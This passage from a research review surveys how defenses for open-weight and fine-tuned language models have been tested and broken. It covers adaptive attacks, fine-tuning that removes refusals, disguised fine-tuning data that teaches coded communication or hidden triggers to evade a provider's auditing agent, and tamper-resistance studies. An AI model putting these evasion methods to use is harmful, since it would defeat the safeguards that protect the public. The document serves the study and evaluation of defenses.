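Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing, random, or far too large or small for standard attacks to follow. Images that fooled these defenses still existed, and new attacks found them. Six of the seven defenses then classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly, while the seventh partly held, at 55%.

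One of the remaining two defenses was adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims, but the resulting classifier labeled only 47% of attacked images correctly. An ordinary classifier labels 95% of unaltered images from the same dataset correctly.

The 2019 guidelines responded to many failures of this kind. Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and say that a defense needs a precise threat model, since otherwise no experiment could contradict its claims. They also suggest simple checks on the attack. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken, and its failure isn't evidence that the defense works.

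*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses faced adaptive attacks in their own papers in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet when the researchers examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, they got past every one, and most were no more robust than an undefended classifier. The developers of twelve of the thirteen acknowledged that the attacks worked.

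Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. They conclude that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses and that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. If that also holds for fine-tuning, an automatic search like TamperBench's will miss some attacks that a person who understood the defense would find.

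Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to show a variety of ideas, not at random, so we can't conclude that every defense of that period would have failed. Their results do show that the words "adaptive attack" in a paper are weak evidence. Developers who have spent months on a defense may not try very hard to break it.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training is one defense that still holds up in tests, but that it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't generalize to other kinds of attack.

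### How far the comparison holds when the attacker changes weights

An attacker who holds the weights can change both the model and the prompts, which makes them strictly more powerful than one who can change only an image. Rando and colleagues add that evaluation is also harder, because the tester has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions and has to choose more training settings correctly. The reasons to distrust a fixed test are therefore at least as strong for open-weight models as they were for image classifiers.

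Qi, Wei and colleagues, who re-tested TAR, suspect that some attacks on it fail because the gradients are very large in the first training steps. If so, the effect would closely resemble the obfuscated gradients of 2018, because the defense would disrupt the attacker's training without removing the knowledge the attacker wants. Large early gradients would also explain why the same attack failed with some random seeds and succeeded with others.

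But the limit on the attacker works differently. For images, ε restricts how much the picture may change, and more computing power doesn't raise it. Papers on fine-tuning usually limit the number of steps or examples, and an attacker can buy more of both. Zloczower and colleagues cite a remark in the 2019 guidelines that few realistic attackers can afford 100 steps but not 1,000. The need for a model that still works does limit an attacker who holds the weights, so the second success condition partly serves the purpose that ε serves for images.

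It is also harder to tell whether an attack succeeded. An image classifier's label is right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a written answer is harmful. An attack that trains a model may also teach it something new, which changing an image can't do. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that a fine-tuning test can make unlearning appear to have failed by teaching the model the information that was supposed to have been removed.

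This matters for defenses like TAR, which are meant to suppress knowledge. If the attack data contain the answers, a high score afterwards doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using harmless texts to recover hazardous knowledge from a model defended with TAR, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the model. The objection is weaker for defenses meant to preserve refusals, because a model that stops refusing is a problem regardless of which data taught it to comply.

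Computing time is another difference. A typical fine-tuning attack on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took Zloczower and colleagues about an hour on one graphics processor, and in their earlier experiments, testing a single model on the full set of harmful prompts took about nine more hours. The time required helps explain why developers try few attacks, but it doesn't make a short list of failed attacks any more convincing.

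The comparison with image classifiers is weakest for fine-tuning services, where the user controls only the data, never sees the weights, and may lose the account after a few suspicious uploads. An adaptive attacker would mostly have to choose data that gets past the service's filter and its particular defense. Even this kind of attack is rare in the papers, and CIFR is the only example in the count by Huang and colleagues.

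### How developers tested fifteen defenses

The review by Zloczower and colleagues covers fifteen methods that a developer can apply before releasing a model, twelve of them published in 2025 or later. It sorts them by which of the two success conditions they try to prevent:

- Twelve try to block harmful learning, so that training on harmful data makes little progress. Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster and TAR are in this group.
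- Three try to make the model useless once someone has trained it to be harmful. These are CTRAP, SEAM and SDD.

The division isn't perfectly clean. SEAM, for example, also trains the model to refuse and makes harmful answers harder to learn.

Although the methods vary a lot, most of the original papers test them against a similar attacker, who runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a loss, an optimizer, an amount of data and a range of settings that the researchers chose in advance. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower and colleagues report that defenses of both types failed once the attacker took account of them.

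This result fits the defenses' formulas, since each assumes something about the attacker that a real attacker doesn't have to match. But the review leaves out methods such as Lisa and SafeInstr, which work only while the provider controls the training, so the result gives little evidence about them.

A test can include many attacks without being adaptive. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little, and that using the same attack to train and test a defense will probably overstate the defense's strength. Both warnings apply to TAR. Most of the attacks in its original test were variations on one approach, and TAR withstood longer versions of a two-phase attack only when its developers had included that attack in training.

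### The case for limited claims

Developers can reply that they never promised to stop every attacker. A defense might aim only to protect careless users, make attacks more expensive, or withstand attacks up to a fixed budget. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that such defenses can be useful and count protection against accidents as progress, as long as papers state their claims clearly.

Limited claims also make criticism fairer. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack refutes a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. An attack outside that model can still show that the defense is of limited use. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple attacks that need no training can get past defenses of this kind. TAR's developers claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, so this finding doesn't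 contradict their claim, but it matters to a model's publisher because attackers can use any method.

Each kind of limited claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What the paper must report |
|---|---|
| Protects careless users | The kinds of customer data tested, the share of training runs that end with a harmful model, and performance on the customers' tasks |
| Raises the attacker's costs | The cheapest successful attack found with and without the defense, including the cost of failed runs and of finding good settings |
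| Holds within a fixed budget | The changes the attacker may make, the limits on data, steps and attempts, and the worst result from attacks designed for this defense |

Only the claim about careless users doesn't need adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, but a customer who uploads bad data by accident isn't an attacker. This claim depends on how often ordinary training goes wrong, which a fixed test can measure if its data resemble what customers upload.

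A claim that a defense makes attacks more expensive needs tests with an attacker who knows the defense, because attackers will use the cheapest method they can find. If a paper tests only one standard attack, its cost figure is an upper bound, and an informed attacker may pay much less. The benefit also depends on who has to pay. If a defense raises the cost of a successful attack from $20 to $2,000, every attacker using a fine-tuning service would have to pay the higher price. But with an open-weight model, one person could pay it and publish the result, and everyone else could download the harmful model for free.

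Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend following the example of ratings for physical safes, which state whether a safe can withstand an expert attacker with fixed resources. A comparable test of a language model would limit the attacker to, say, 500 fine-tuning steps and 1,000 examples, and let someone who has studied the defense decide how to use them.

A time limit makes sense for testing a safe, because a burglar has to finish before anyone notices. It also makes sense for a fine-tuning service, where the provider decides when training stops. But nobody interrupts an attacker who is training a private copy of an open-weight model, so a 500-step limit is harder to justify as a description of real attackers. Carlini and colleagues ask that a threat model for a security defense realistically describe some adversary.

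Such a limit can still be useful for research. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers say whether they aim to secure real systems or to understand a well-defined problem, and a fixed budget suits the second aim. Testing a defense for 500 steps doesn't show that it would hold for 5,000, but it can rule out a defense that fails within 500, since that defense would also fail against an attacker who is free to train for longer.

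Whatever they claim, developers should report the model's general ability before and after each attack and describe the adaptive attacks that failed as well as the ones that worked. Tramèr and colleagues point out that papers usually show only the final, successful attack, so readers can't learn how the attackers found it or what else they tried. Developers should also release the defended model and the code so that others can test the defense without rebuilding it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as testing them.

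## What developers and fine-tuning services can conclude from the results

Few published results are useful to everyone choosing a defense. A developer about to release weights faces a different attacker from a provider that fine-tunes models for customers, and a company that adapts a model with its own harmless data may face no attacker.

### A developer about to release weights

The open-weight threat models for RepNoise, TAR and TamperBench fit a developer who releases model weights. The developer can rely more on the failures in those tests than on the successes, because there is little reason to trust a defense that broke on a similar model. Results for Lisa and SafeInstr don't apply to this developer, because those defenses act during the user's training, which the developer doesn't control.

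A cautious developer would therefore assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and would test what it can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

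They assumed a skilled attacker who has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who can collect specialist data but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than ten thousand times the "tens of dollars" that Casper and colleagues estimate for an attack of several thousand steps.

Additional training brought the refusal rate for unsafe prompts close to 0% without reducing general ability. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the additional training the model beat the human-expert baseline of about 20%.

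The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference. Neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

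Academic papers usually compare a defended model with an undefended one. Wallace and colleagues instead compared an attacked version of gpt-oss with the other models an attacker could use, to estimate how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers can already do. They didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss adds.

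According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would count as High. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which correspond to the threshold φ in the *Immunization* framework, but did not share them.

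METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published text, and OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

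Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar decision about two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and did a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

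Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that every release can pass this kind of comparison while the overall risk keeps rising, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. They recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

Few developers report testing their models against tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model from each of the ten most-downloaded organizations that had released language models in 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported such tests. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering, so there is no sign that any of them used a defense like TAR or Booster. Developers may have done work that they didn't document, and the count ends in October 2025, before Inkling.

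Casper and colleagues also report that no standard procedure for tampering tests exists yet, although evaluations are central to emerging rules for AI. In its model card, OpenAI calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". This principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify the number of steps or attempts, or an acceptable score, so two developers could both follow it and run tests of very different strength.

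### Filtering out the knowledge before training

A developer that trains its own model can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. This filter didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

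O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text on the removed subject, over as many as 10,000 steps. Afterwards, the filtered models still had much less of the hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one. They report that this resistance was more than ten times that of methods applied after pretraining. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, but at only one learning rate.

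O'Brien and colleagues also found a problem with WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark used for TAR. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right, far above the 25% expected by chance. A model whose score rises from 25% to 40% may therefore only have become better at spotting likely answers. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate test in which the model never saw the options together.

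Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. Filtering could therefore also help a publisher who worries about careless users.

Filtering has limits, however. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a document with the answer, so filtering may not be enough for a model with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied document together. Filtering also seems to work better for technical knowledge than for general behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.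 A developer who wants a model to keep refusing to write phishing emails would need a different defense.

Lightly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about filtering.

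*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a re-test from October 2026, questions how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from missing knowledge. Without using any data or training, the researchers rescaled some of the filtered model's weights so that its answers stayed the same but fine-tuning changed it faster. They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds.

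| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The researchers conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models disappeared on the training questions, which a model can memorize. On new questions, it shrank from about 15 points to 6, which is a little under twice its standard error with so few runs. The test was also about one-thirtieth as long as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so we don't know whether the rescaled model would also catch up in a long attack on scientific texts. The test does show that the number of steps a model withstands depends partly on something an attacker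 can change with almost no effort.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes beyond filtering by suppressing the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's ability to predict such text. The result is promising, but it concerns ordinary medical text and a small model. Developers also can't add this defense to a model they have already trained.

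The long attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

The tests for open-weight models therefore differ in almost everything that matters to a release decision:

| Test | Attack budget | What it measures | Main comparison |
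|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 500 steps by default | Hazardous knowledge | Undefended model |
| TamperBench | Up to 1,024 steps, 40 trials per fine-tuning attack | Compliance with harmful requests | Undefended model |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Up to 10,000 steps, four runs | Hazardous knowledge | Unfiltered model |
| gpt-oss | A seven-figure computing budget | Difficult biology and hacking tasks | o3, other open models and human experts |

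A highly capable model might be a bad risk even if it does well on TamperBench, while a weak model that does very poorly might still be safe to release because it contains no dangerous knowledge.

### A provider of a fine-tuning service

The papers on Vaccine, Booster, Lisa and Surgery describe this provider's situation, as do the comparisons by Alssum and colleagues, in which mixing in safety examples removed most of the harm. The provider can use those results to decide what to try first. If it sets the learning rate itself, it can largely ignore attacks that depend on unusual rates.

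A fine-tuning service can't assume, as most of these papers do, that hostile customers will upload plain BeaverTails examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied customers who disguise their data. They ran eight attacks and five harmless jobs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Some attacks taught the model to communicate in a code, and another hid a small share of harmful examples in ordinary data. All eight attacks got past the service's existing checks.

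Egler and colleagues propose an auditing agent, a language model that investigates each fine-tuning job before the provider deploys the fine-tuned model. The agent can read the uploaded data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run harm tests adapted to what it finds in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor and audited each job 20 times.

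With all its tools, the auditor caught the attack in 90 of the 160 audits of hostile jobs (56.2%), at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are imprecise because the 1% is a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. When the researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm, detection fell to 10 of the 160 audits. A more elaborate version, in which one agent reviewed ten separate audits, caught 49.4% with no false alarms.

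The auditor did much worse when it could only run a standard harm test with a fixed set of harmful requests, catching 19.4% of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Some of the models gave harmful answers only to requests that were written in a particular code or contained a particular trigger. The harmful scores in *Booster* and similar papers come from plain requests, so a model with such hidden behavior could score well on them.

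Hostile jobs are probably rare, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most flagged jobs could be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them hostile. At the published rates, the auditor would catch about six of the ten and flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be hostile. The provider could send flagged jobs to a human reviewer, but closing those customers' accounts automatically would be unfair.

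The auditor also gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of getting through, an attacker who made three would have an 82% chance of at least one success, unless the provider noticed the pattern of uploads.

A provider could combine an auditor with a defense like Lisa, but it would have to run its own tests of the combination. Li and colleagues found in experiments that a defense designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

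Some of the auditor's false alarms were arguably correct. One harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri, and the model then sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful. The study also counts Alpaca as harmless, even though Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on it weakens refusals. A provider that wants to catch accidental damage should count such jobs separately from attacks, because the customer has done nothing wrong and needs help with the training.

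### A company with harmless data

A company that trains on its own data and has checked it is in the p = 0 case. Results for 10% harmful data are of little use to it, and it doesn't need a defense that withstands thousands of hostile training steps. The most relevant evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Fraser and colleagues, who measured how training on ordinary datasets affects refusals. Those results vary so much with the data and settings that the company can use them to decide what to check but not to predict what it will find. Li and colleagues likewise found that a defense's effect depends on the model's architecture and earlier safety training.

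Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune an open chat model on 5,000 customer conversations and use the result on its website. (The figures in this example are invented.) The bank decides that the model may comply with at most 4% of harmful requests. The original model complies with 2%, and the fine-tuned model with 9%.

The bank first lowers the learning rate, as the results of Kim and colleagues suggest, and compliance falls to 6%. It then adds safety examples, and the model complies with 15 of 500 harmful requests, or 3%. This is below the limit, but with so few requests the true rate could still be nearly 5%. The bank repeats the test with 2,000 requests, and the model complies with 60. The rate is still 3%, but the bank can now be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 4%.

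The model also refuses 12% of ordinary banking questions, up from 2%, and these refusals would annoy customers far more often than harmful answers would occur. The bank could retry with fewer safety examples, since Lisa and DER needed only 50 in the tests by Alssum and colleagues. If that failed, the bank could use the 6% model and screen its answers, because it controls both the website and the training.

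No published result could replace the bank's own tests of:

- **The original model**, on the same questions and with the same judge, so that the bank knows what fine-tuning changed.
- **The exact copy it will deploy**, because scores vary with the random seed. The bank can train five copies and keep the safest, but it should test that copy again on new questions, because the lowest of five scores is partly luck.
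- **Several kinds of harmful request**, including fraud and other requests that a bank's visitors might make, because a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.
- **Disguised requests**, against which better training settings helped much less in the tests by Kim and colleagues.
- **Harmless requests and the bank's own task**, with full written answers, to catch needless refusals and lost ability.

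The bank has to repeat these tests whenever it changes the training data or the starting model. Customers of a fine-tuning service don't always choose when the starting model changes. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), OpenAI's planned shutdown included models that customers had fine-tuned. A customer who moves to a new starting model can reuse the old training data but has to repeat the safety tests.
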